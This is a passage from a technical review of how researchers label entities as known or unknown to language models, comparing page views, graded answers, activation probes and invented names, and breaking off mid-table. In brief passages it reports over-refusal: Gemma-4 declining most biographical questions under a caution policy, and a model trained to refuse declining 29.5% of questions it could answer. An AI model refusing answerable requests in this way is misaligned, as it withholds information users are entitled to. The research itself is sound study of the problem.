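A model can fail to produce a fact it has stored even in 170 tries. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked only about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because these are hard to guess. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

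They then trained a classifier on the model's activations as it processes a question and a proposed answer. The classifier estimates whether the answer is right, so unlike a pre-answer probe, it needs an answer as input. On 9% of the questions, it scored the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 tries.

One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer on record. The classifier still ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

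Ranking the true answer first is weaker evidence of knowledge than producing it. The B58 question had only four wrong candidates, so a random score would put "Volvo Buses" above all of them one time in five. Some of the 9% may be due to such luck. But luck can't easily explain why, for all three models and all four kinds of question, the classifier ranked answers better than the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

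Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap without looking at activations. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and each model answered each question eight times. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

The study used an easy test and a hard one. In the easy test, the model received the Wikipedia text up to just before the answer, usually about 100 words, and had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. It counted as having stored the fact if it passed either task. In the hard test, the model had to answer four questions without the surrounding text, and it counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four. Two of the questions reversed the fact, so the model might have to say where Oasis played its first gig and also which band played its first gig at the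 Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts according to the easy test. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. The same model can therefore appear to know nearly all of these facts or only about 70% of them, depending on whether the rule requires one success with help or four without it.

The easy test may be somewhat too easy, since a model can infer a lot from 100 words about a band. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess and by not letting the models reason during that test.

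The gap was widest for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But it directly recalled only 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 85% from the most-viewed. So when an obscure entity is labeled unknown to a large model, the model may often have stored facts about it but be unable to recall them directly.

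Whether this is a flaw in accuracy labels depends on their purpose. If someone asks for an athlete's birthplace, and the model has stored it but never produces it, the model would answer wrongly. It should therefore abstain, and unknown is the right label. In a study of what the model has stored, the label is misleading, because a classifier that correctly marks the entity as known would be scored as wrong.

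Researchers must also label entities and test abstention under the same conditions. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that reasoning models couldn't recall directly. If researchers label entities from the model's direct answers and then test abstention with reasoning turned on, the model will be able to recall facts about some of the entities labeled unknown.

### The label belongs partly to the name

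A label can change with the name used for an entity, even when the model, the entity and the fact stay the same. In Che and Li's alias experiment, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B succeeded on 56 more of the 500 questions with the common name than with the rare one, a difference of 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 7.6 to 14.8). On at least 56 questions, therefore, it succeeded with the common name and failed with the rare one.

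Che and Li also copied the model's full residual stream at the last token of the common name into the run with the rare name. This raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the whole difference. The model therefore had the information it needed to answer most of these questions but did not retrieve it when given the rare name.

Each pair contributes only one question, so the experiment doesn't show how often using an alias would change a label based on several attributes. The alias would matter most for entities near a threshold. If the model gets two attributes of a film right under its usual title, missing one of them under an alias moves the film from the known group to the discarded one, and missing both makes it unknown.

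The simplest precaution is to label each entity under the exact name used in the abstention test. A label made with a full title shouldn't be reused for a question that uses an abbreviation. If the model abstains from a question about "BFP4F", a rare alias of *Battlefield Play4Free*, that may be a sensible response because it can recall little from that name, even if it knows the game.

The scoring method needs similar care. Che and Li scored these answers by matching them against a list of accepted answers, because the language model that judged their other responses missed some acceptable variants.

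### When the model declines to answer

Accuracy labels require grading every response, but a refusal states neither a correct fact nor a false one. A grader with only two options, "correct" and "incorrect", has to count each refusal as one or the other.

Brzezinka ran into this problem with Gemma-4-12B. He estimates that his judge, Claude Opus 4.8, marked about 88% of Gemma's explicit refusals as correct, but a recount in the same study found 327 of 543, or 60%. Either way, refusals made up much of what the judge counted as correct. Gemma's error rate was 60% with refusals graded this way, and 90% on the entities it answered about.

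The grading then made a probe appear to perform worse than chance on Gemma-4. Brzezinka had trained the probe to tell real entities from invented ones, and he tested whether low familiarity also predicted wrong answers. It did for the other three models, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.91, but for Gemma-4 the AUROC was 0.409.

Gemma-4 tended to refuse questions about unfamiliar entities, and the judge often marked these refusals correct. The model tended to answer questions about more familiar entities, but usually wrongly, and the judge marked those wrong answers incorrect. Low familiarity was therefore associated with "correct" verdicts. The probe was detecting familiarity as intended, but the verdicts depended on both the model's knowledge and its willingness to answer.

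Removing the refusals does not show what the AUROC should have been. Gemma-4 got only 13 of the 149 entities it did answer about mostly right, which Brzezinka considers too few for an estimate. The size of the distortion also depends on the judge. With the same instructions, the second judge, GPT-5.2, marked 20% of a sample of Gemma-4's answers correct, compared with 37% for Claude.

Counting every refusal as incorrect is also a problem, because a model may decline for reasons other than ignorance. Gemma-4 refused 52–64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. Counting refusals as errors would put many people in the unknown group because of that policy, even though the model may know about them.

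A third option is to leave refusals out. Calderon and colleagues excluded responses that made no attempt at an answer, along with partly correct ones. This is harmless in their data, where such responses make up less than 5% of the total. In Brzezinka's data, it would remove 533 of Gemma-4's 1,200 answers about real entities. Most of these are about unfamiliar entities, which an abstention study needs in its unknown group.

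The best approach is to grade each response as correct, incorrect or abstained, and to report abstentions separately from the accuracy of the answers. Brzezinka did this in a second pass over all 4,800 answers. The new grades agreed with a simple list of refusal phrases on 99% of the answers, so unprompted refusals seem easy to recognize. Abstentions are harder to recognize in steered responses. Che and Li scored the same 400 steered responses with a list of phrases and with a language model as judge, and found abstention rates of 92.3% and 79.0% respectively.

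Even a three-way grade can't show whether a model that abstained would have answered correctly. To find out, the researcher has to get an answer another way, for instance by having the model's base version complete a sentence.

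## Labels from activations read before the answer

A pre-answer probe needs only the activations that the question produces, so it can label an entity even if the model declines to answer. But it has to learn from entities already labeled by popularity, accuracy or invention. Researchers can therefore use it to extend one of those labels to new entities, but not to replace them.

### How to build a probe

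To build a probe, a researcher picks a token and a layer, runs each question through the model once and saves the activations at that point. Logistic regression then turns the saved activations h into a probability:

P(unknown) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. If w·h + b is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is 2, the probability is 88%.

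How well a probe fits its training entities shows very little about how well it will label others. The smallest model in Brzezinka's study of famous and invented athletes has 1,536 activations per token, and he had 84 names. With so many more weights than names, logistic regression could almost certainly separate the two groups even if the labels were random. He therefore penalized large weights and scored each name with a probe trained on other names.

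Choosing the best of many layers also inflates the result. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the athletes and scored the other half, the average AUROC was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99–1.00 when he used all the athletes for both. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) set aside 10,000 trivia questions just for choosing the layer. Their AUROC was low in the early layers and leveled off around the middle of the model. They used the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers instead of logistic regression, and this worked as well with 2,560 questions as with 48,540.

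Testing probes on the same names they were trained on can also hide weak transfer between languages. In his follow-up study, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same entities, and vice versa. The probes kept 96–101% of their AUROC. When he repeated the test with names the probes had not trained on, probes on the Bielik models still kept 98–100%, but those on the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74–93%.

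### What the score means

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the labels used to train it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. Their predictions differed, and the first probe was right more often than the model's own answers.

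In an early paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They trained on accuracy, defining the true P(IK) as the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. After training on trivia, the predictor could partly tell which arithmetic and coding questions the model would get right, but its probabilities for those questions were poorly calibrated.

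Kadavath and colleagues also noted that any accuracy probe may learn how hard a question is for models in general rather than whether this model can answer it. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text and found that each was better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The predictor therefore learned something specific to the model, though the effect was small.

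Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, studied entities rather than questions. They gave a model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the activations at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. They trained a probe on this average to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions each, and held out 20% for testing.

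Across six models, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with accuracy on the test entities, compared with 0.25–0.32 for page views. That comparison is somewhat unfair to page views, because Gottesman and Geva used raw counts, which a few famous pages dominate. When they used a log scale instead, the probe still did better in every case, though in one test, on the accuracy of generated biographies, the correlation was 0.66 for the probe and 0.65 for page views.

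An accuracy probe can stop matching accuracy after fine-tuning. In another experiment, Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. Accuracy on those entities rose by 16 percentage points on average, and the probe's score rose by a similar amount. But fine-tuning also made the model worse on other entities. Gottesman and Geva picked out 85 entities on which accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24% while the score had barely changed. When they bypassed the later layers of the fine-tuned model, accuracy returned almost to its original level, so the model still had the facts but no longer produced them. A label based on the old probe would mark these entities as better known than the model's answers suggest.

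A single score per entity also can't show which facts the model is missing. Gottesman and Geva note that their probe might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted success on individual questions and tested the difficulty problem more directly. They compared their probe with classifiers that used only the text of the question. On trivia like that used in training, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. A probe can thus get a high AUROC on familiar kinds of question without using anything specific to the model. On new kinds of factual question, the probe usually had the advantage, but on grade-school math neither method did much better than guessing:

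| Questions | Probe AUROC | Text classifier AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Grade-school math problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

Individual cases suggest that even this accuracy probe partly measures how well known a name is. Mistral 7B gave the wrong birth year for A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, but the probe gave that question one of its highest scores among those answered incorrectly. The model gave the right year for the actor Jim Carter, and that question got one of the lowest scores among those answered correctly. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored even lower than those they answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted such replies as wrong when training the probe, so it may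 have partly learned to predict abstention.

Researchers also have to decide how to label questions that a model sometimes gets right. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labeled a question known if all sampled answers were right and unknown if all were wrong. This gives a probe clear examples but none of the cases in between. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) instead trained a probe to predict the probability that an answer sampled from the model would be wrong, so a question that the model gets right half the time has a target of 0.5.

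If a model reasons before answering, a researcher can also read its activations partway through the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this after 48 tokens, using only cases where no answer had appeared yet. The activations predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, versus 0.515 for simple features of the text. But they had no general advantage over a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the visible text.

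### Measures that need no trained weights

Brzezinka also tested activation dispersion, a measure of how widely activity spreads across a layer's neurons. He expected recall of a known entity to concentrate activity in fewer neurons. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the neurons' activations, each neuron's share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

He then computed two summaries of these shares:

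concentration = p₁² + p₂² + …

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If four neurons have activations of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the concentration is 1. If all four have an activation of 1, it is 0.25. Dividing 1 by the concentration gives the effective number of active neurons, which is one in the first case and four in the second. Entropy rises as activity spreads out.

Neither formula has weights to train, but Brzezinka still needed labels to find the layer and formula that best separated known from invented entities. He also had to cap extreme activations, because a few neurons can have huge values for almost any input. In the smallest Bielik model, entropy at layer 22 had an AUROC of about 0.94 when he capped the top 1% of values, but 0.51 when he capped the top 5%. Other layers still worked with the 5% cap, so the general result holds, but a setting from one experiment may fail in another.

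First-token entropy is a simpler measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer. It is low when one token gets most of the probability. It separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of roughly 0.7–0.8, well below that of the probes. One likely reason is that many answers start by repeating the name, which is easy to predict for both known and unknown people.

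### Famous, obscure and invented names

For his first study, Brzezinka chose 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented entities in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The famous ones include Robert Lewandowski and Warsaw, and the invented ones have plausible Polish names like "Roman Lewandowicz". He put all 504 names into short questions and ran the questions through four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters.

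In every category and every model, the probe separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of at least 0.988, and the better dispersion measure reached at least 0.946. The results for athletes show which distinctions are easy and which are hard:

| Athletes compared | Probe AUROC | Dispersion AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Famous and invented | 0.99–1.00 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
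| Obscure and invented | 0.82–0.91 | 0.70–0.82 |
| Famous, with right and wrong answers | 0.58–0.93 | 0.68–0.78 |

The comparison between famous and obscure athletes is the best evidence that the probes detect familiarity. All of these names are real, so the odd spelling of invented names can't explain the result.

The last row covers only the 42 famous athletes. A language model graded five answers about each one, and Brzezinka tried several rules for how many had to be right to put an athlete in the right group rather than the wrong group. The table includes the eight combinations of model and rule that left at least eight athletes in each group. The highest value, 0.93, is for the 11-billion-parameter model, with 9 athletes in the wrong group and 33 in the right one. The lowest, 0.58, is for the smallest model and the most even split, 23 to 19. A probe trained on shuffled labels reached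 0.68 with the same model and split. These results don't show that a probe can reliably predict which familiar athletes a model will get wrong, but the groups are too small to rule it out.

The larger models improved much more at answering than at telling famous names from invented ones. Under a grading rule that tolerated harmless omissions, the four models got 6, 16, 24 and 33 of the 42 famous athletes right in all five answers. The smallest model already separated the two groups of names with an AUROC of 0.99.

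The models almost never acted on this information. Brzezinka had another language model check all 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of which concerned obscure or invented ones. It found two refusals and one hedged answer. The instruction to reply in one sentence may have discouraged abstention, but Gemma-4-12B often refused under the same instruction. It declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. A probe that marks an entity as unfamiliar therefore doesn't predict whether the model will abstain. This is an advantage for an abstention study because the label doesn't depend on the behavior the study measures.

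Gemma-4 also shows why a probe can be more accurate than its training labels. On average, Gemma-4-12B's probe separated famous from invented entities less well, with an AUROC of 0.91. The separation was weakest for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. Under strict grading, the model gave five correct answers for only 7 of the 42 famous athletes. Gemma-4 probably didn't know some of the names Brzezinka labeled known, so some of the probe's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

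Probes usually worked on categories they had not been trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.92–0.99. The exceptions involved cities. In the 7-billion-parameter Bielik model, a probe trained on cities reached only 0.64 on athletes. City questions began with the Polish for "what is", while questions about people began with "who is". When Brzezinka used the same opening for cities and writers, probes trained on writers separated real from invented cities almost perfectly. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, at 0.82–0.98. It therefore helps to keep the wording fixed and test each kind of entity separately when using one probe for several kinds.

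### Familiarity, popularity and correct answers

Brzezinka's second study uses a larger set of Polish entities at ten levels of popularity and lets readers compare one model's probe with all three other labels.

| Model | Real vs. invented (AUROC) | Wrong vs. right answers (AUROC) | Correlation with page views |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.764 | 0.567 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.722 | 0.277 |
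| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | not meaningful | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.914 | 0.111 |

Gemma-4 has no usable value in the middle column because the grader counted many of its refusals as correct. Qwen3's 0.914 is the highest value in that column, but its right-answer group has only seven entities, and the 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.99. PLLuM's right-answer group has 25 entities. Bielik's 0.764 is the most reliable of the three values, and it is clearly lower than the same probe's 0.934 for real and invented names.

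The first column doesn't measure familiarity alone either. A classifier given only the letters in the names reached 0.786. The probes scored higher, but spelling may account for part of their success.

The correlations with page views vary far more between models than the other results do. Bielik's probe gave higher scores to more popular entities across the full range of popularity, while the probes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 mostly separated real names from invented ones. Training on Polish text seems to be the cause. PLLuM-12B is Mistral-NeMo with further training on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.102 to 0.277. The same kind of training raised it from 0.193 to 0.359 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The page views were the same before and after, so the change came from the models.

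These correlations aren't fully independent evidence, because Brzezinka trained the probes to distinguish the most popular 30% of entities from invented ones. That training itself favors higher scores for popular entities. But familiarity still helped predict wrong answers from Bielik and Qwen3 after he accounted for page views and entity type, so it contains some information about a model's knowledge beyond popularity.

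To label entities, a researcher must also turn the score into a yes or no, which requires predicted probabilities that match actual frequencies. Calibration error measures the average gap between the two. If a probe gives a group of entities a 30% chance of being unknown, and the model answers wrongly about 90% of them, the gap is 0.60. When Brzezinka treated his probes' outputs as probabilities of a wrong answer, the calibration error was 0.41–0.64. The probes had learned to detect invented names, but the models also answered wrongly about most real ones.

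He then fitted a new curve from the same scores to the models' actual errors. The calibration error fell to 0.039 for Bielik, 0.049 for PLLuM, 0.063 for Gemma-4 and 0.000 for Qwen3. A low calibration error doesn't show that the scores separate known entities from unknown ones. Qwen3 was wrong about 98% of the time, so giving every entity a 98% chance of a wrong answer would also produce a calibration error near zero. Refitting makes a cutoff such as 50% more sensible, but it doesn't make the score better at ranking entities.

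### Wrong answers about familiar entities

Familiarity predicts correct answers only moderately well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on what it learned about an entity, which can also lead to a wrong answer. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he worked. If the model says that an obscure person called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has no such association to draw on.

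To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as driven by association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. About 16% of the wrong answers met this test.

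| Method | Right answers vs. errors without association (AUROC) | Right answers vs. errors from association (AUROC) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe at the last token of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from how they sorted the errors. They put errors that depended little on the name into one group, so that group should be easier for a probe that detects information about the name. But page views, which they didn't use in the sorting, show the same gap. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

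The errors that probes miss are also more common for popular entities. Errors from association made up 1% of all answers in the least popular third of the scale and 14% in the most popular third, where other errors made up 34%.

Whether a probe is wrong about Obama depends on whether it is supposed to label the entity or the question. The model can answer many questions about him correctly, so "known" is the right label for the entity, but not for the question about his birthplace. If steering made the model abstain from that question, a researcher using the entity label would count the abstention as a collateral refusal, even though it prevented a false answer.

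Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model to refuse when it would be wrong. After training on errors not caused by association, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those where association caused the error. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

### What probes are good for, and when they become circular

Probes have strong practical advantages. A trained probe labels a new entity from a single pass through the question. *HALP* (2026), which applies the method to models that take both images and text, puts the added computation at less than 1% of that needed to generate an answer. The probe's score is graded, so a researcher can move the cutoff or study borderline entities separately. Like page views, the score is available before the model answers.

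The main alternative that uses the model's own output is semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning. In Brzezinka's second study, it needed five answers and a second language model to compare them. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.76–0.81 across the four models. It was more consistent than the probes, but he could not show a significant difference between the best method and the next best for any single model.

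Despite these advantages, a steering experiment's result is partly circular if the same probe supplies the steering direction from its weights and labels the entities used to score the experiment.

Suppose a probe labels an entity unknown if its score is above 0, a model abstains if the score is above 4, and steering adds 3.5 to every score.

| Entity | Original score | Probe label | Label from the model's answers | Steered score | Result |
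|---|---:|---|---|---:|---|
| A | 3 | Unknown | Unknown | 6.5 | Abstains |
| B | 2 | Unknown | Unknown | 5.5 | Abstains |
| C | 1 | Unknown | Known | 4.5 | Abstains |
| D | −1 | Known | Known | 2.5 | Answers |
| E | −2 | Known | Unknown | 1.5 | Answers |
| F | −3 | Known | Known | 0.5 | Answers |

Steering precision is 100% and the collateral refusal rate is 0% with the probe's labels, compared with 67% and 33% with labels from the model's answers. Steering raises every score by the same amount, so the entities that the probe labels unknown always reach the cutoff first. The probe's labels would therefore give a perfect result even if the score measured only how unusual a name looks.

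In a real model, abstention depends on more than one direction, so the effect would be less complete. But testing on new entities wouldn't remove it, because the same direction would still determine both the labels and the abstentions.

Brzezinka's own steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B avoids the full problem because he scored it by whether athletes were famous, obscure or invented, not by a probe. But he used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it. To check whether this mattered, he built the direction from some athletes and used it to separate others. The AUROC was 0.800, compared with 0.802 without holding any out, so the direction doesn't depend on those particular names. It may still reflect fame or spelling, as he acknowledges, because the same kinds of label define the groups in both steps.

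The simplest way to avoid circularity is to score the experiment with labels made without the probe. A researcher could use a probe to find the direction, then label each test entity from the unsteered model's answers to several questions about it. If steering precision is high under the probe's labels but much lower under the answer-based labels, the direction probably tracks familiarity or the look of a name more than the facts the model can recall.

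## Test sets of invented and too-recent entities

An invented entity seems to be the clearest example of an unknown one. There are no facts about it for the model to recall, so researchers can label it unknown without page views, graded answers or a probe. If a model gives a birthplace for Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, it must have fabricated the answer.

This reasoning applies only to entities invented for the test. Sherlock Holmes doesn't exist either, but a model can correctly give his address. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measures whether a model treats an entity as real, and therefore separates 49 fictional entities like Holmes from 47 invented ones like "Dornwick Plateau".

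A specific reply about a made-up entity can still be true of something else. Jung and Gonen (2026) note in *PhantomBench*, a benchmark of more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, that models sometimes substitute a similar name without saying so. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model may describe the real death-inducing signaling complex. They also read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false or invented claims in 11.

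### How to invent an entity

Test sets can use entities invented in one of four common ways, or real entities that are too recent for the model to know.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin a new name | Norlandia | The name may look invented |
| Alter a real title | *20 Angry Men* | It may look like a typing error |
| Recombine parts of real names | Wilson Brown | It may match something real |
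| Describe a false event | The Treaty of Valmora | The question implies that it happened |
| Use a recent real entity | A song released last month | Newer models may know it |

Altered names are the hardest to label. Ferrando and colleagues show that their unknown-entity latent activates on *20 Angry Men*, the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan". But a user who types "Michael Joordan" almost certainly means Michael Jordan, so a helpful model would answer the question. A test that labels the misspelled name unknown would count that answer as a failure.

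Names made by recombining real ones need to be checked against existing text, because some will match phrases that people actually use. Jung and Gonen made entities by splitting real names into a frame, such as "Battle for", and a specific part, such as "Wagner", and joining pieces of different names. They made new terms by swapping and blending words. They then searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and found 31,001 of them (28%), which they would otherwise have labeled nonexistent. More than 5,000 of those appeared over 1,000 times each.

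An exact search still misses some matches. When Jung and Gonen checked part of the benchmark further, a web search flagged 4.6% of the items as existing, and 6.9% had variants that appeared in real text. Removing these items did not change their findings.

Invented names of people are harder to check against real ones because few people have a web page. Brzezinka acknowledges that some of the invented names in his first study may belong to obscure real people, but argues that the models would not know those people either. That is a good defense if the label means that the model has no facts about the person, but if it means that the person doesn't exist, a match with a real person makes the label wrong.

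Some researchers also screen invented entities with the model they are testing. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* dropped entities when Llama-3.3-70B misjudged whether they were real. This removed only five of 156 candidates, but four of the five were invented, about 8% of the invented group. Those four are the invented entities the model is most likely to fabricate answers about, so dropping them would make it look slightly better at abstaining.

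### Entities newer than the training text

A real entity that appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff has facts the model had no chance to learn. Its name comes from the same kinds of sources as the names of known entities, such as parents, record companies or film studios, so a probe can't separate it from known entities just by telling invented names from real ones.

Ferrando and colleagues used accuracy labels to choose latents. To check these latents, they measured how often each was active on the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024.

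| Share of titles on which it was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

In all three models, the unknown-entity latent was active much more often than the known-entity latent. But in the two Gemma models, the unknown-entity latent was inactive on almost half of the songs. One likely reason is that songwriters reuse titles and everyday phrases, so a model may have seen a new song's title many times even though the song itself is correctly labeled "unknown".

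The "unknown" label on a recent entity also expires as new models are trained. A song from late 2024 is unknown to Gemma 2 but may be known to a model trained in 2026. Another problem is that people write about some events and works before they happen or are released. A model trained in 2024 can know that Los Angeles will host the 2028 Olympics, so scheduled events and sequels are poor choices for these test sets.

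### When the name gives the answer away

A test of invented names may measure whether a name looks invented rather than whether the model has seen it. Brzezinka's second study shows that this is hard to prevent, even with careful screening.

All 240 of his invented names are well-formed in Polish. He looked up each name as a page title and in a full-text search to rule out existing entities. He then chose names so that their length in tokens would not distinguish them from real ones. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.50–0.57 with the tokenizers of the smallest and largest Bielik models, and at most 0.56 in a later check covering all four model families.

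Length matching has to cover every tokenizer because different models split the same name differently. In Brzezinka's first study, athletes' names took 2–8 tokens in the smaller Bielik models and 4–11 in the larger ones. Exact matching is sometimes impossible because a few major Polish cities are a single token in the smaller models, while an invented town always takes several. Token count alone therefore separated famous cities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.637.

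In the second study, Brzezinka also trained classifiers on the names alone, without a language model. Those using simple measures such as length scored at most 0.61, but one using short character sequences scored 0.786, so the names still differed in spelling after being matched for length. He notes that he did not control for character sequences, how common the parts of each name were, or how natural its word forms were.

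His probes scored 0.07–0.15 higher than this classifier. The 0.786 is closer to a minimum for what the look of a name can explain, though he describes it as a ceiling. A language model was trained on far more Polish than the classifier's small list of names, so it can probably distinguish natural-sounding surnames much better. Some of the probes' advantage could therefore also come from how the names look. His comparison of famous and obscure athletes remains the better evidence against this explanation, and he suggests using entities from after the cutoff as a further check.

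Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether their latents simply respond to how predictable a word is. They compared each latent's activation on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given to the current token. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent, and they judged both negligible.

The result for the known-entity latent is less reassuring than it looks because that latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, the difference in average predictability between the two sets of tokens, in standard deviations, would be

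difference = correlation / √(q(1 − q)) = 0.067 / √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.87

where q is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. So even a very small correlation could mean that the latent is active on much more predictable tokens than average. The same calculation gives no difference for the unknown-entity latent, although Ferrando and colleagues did notice that tokens where such latents were active tended to be somewhat less predictable.

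A researcher can avoid the spelling problem by inventing all the names and teaching the model about some of them. Researchers can do this with TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tune a model on the authors' details, so they know exactly what it was taught. If they choose at random which authors to include, the names of the included and held-out authors differ only by chance. However, a model may not store facts from a short round of fine-tuning in the same way as facts that appeared repeatedly in its original training.

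### Obvious and plausible inventions

Galeone and colleagues used two sets of questions with Gemma 2 2B. The first has 50 questions about obviously invented entities, such as one about the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. The second, harder set has 115 questions and adds plausible inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora.

On the first set, a linear probe perfectly separated invented and real entities at layer 5 and every later layer (AUROC 1.000). The output of a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, separated them equally well.

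Galeone and colleagues address the objection that the probe might be detecting surface features of the question. They reply that the same attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. They argue that the head must be tracking how well the model knows each entity, since both groups are real and the questions have the same form.

This reply rules out a detector that responds only to invented names, but not one that responds to how common a name is, since "France" appears in text far more often than "Nauru". They also found that the length of the vector that represents a name's token before any layer has processed it was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly. That vector is the same in every question, so it can't reflect an attempt to recall facts. A classifier could therefore separate much of this set using the name alone.

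On the harder set, they recorded how the chat model behaved without steering.

| Questions | Number | Unsteered result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obvious inventions | 30 | 40% abstained |
| Plausible inventions | 30 | 13% abstained |
| Easy real facts | 25 | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | 100% correct |
| Odd-sounding real places | 10 | 60% correct |

The model never abstained on a real entity. It answered all 20 questions about obscure entities correctly, so an accuracy label would count those entities as known. They are a good test of whether steering makes the model refuse questions it can answer, but they can't show how it treats real entities it doesn't know.

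The drop from 40% to 13% is a drop from 12 abstentions to 4, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its cause is also unclear. "Valmora" doesn't look obviously more real than "Karvistan", one of the obvious inventions, and Galeone and colleagues concede that another person might sort some of the items differently. The kind of question also differs, since "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" presupposes that the treaty existed and that somebody signed it.

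The perfect AUROC was measured on obvious inventions, but the abstention rate was lowest on plausible ones. These results therefore don't prove that the model recognized the Treaty of Valmora as fictional and invented a signatory anyway. Showing that would require running the probe on the plausible inventions as well.

### What larger benchmarks add

Larger benchmarks confirm that abstention depends heavily on how researchers make the entity and what they ask about it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of making names. It recombined words from databases of species and medicines into 8,000 names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against the same databases. It also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and checked these with a web search.

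A pitfall of the second method is that models often recognize that names they generated are not real. Bang and colleagues therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, and rotated the roles.

One test measured how often each model treated an invented entity as real, and another measured how often the model declined to answer Wikipedia-based questions.

| Model | Accepted recombined names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products | Declined answerable questions |
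|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |
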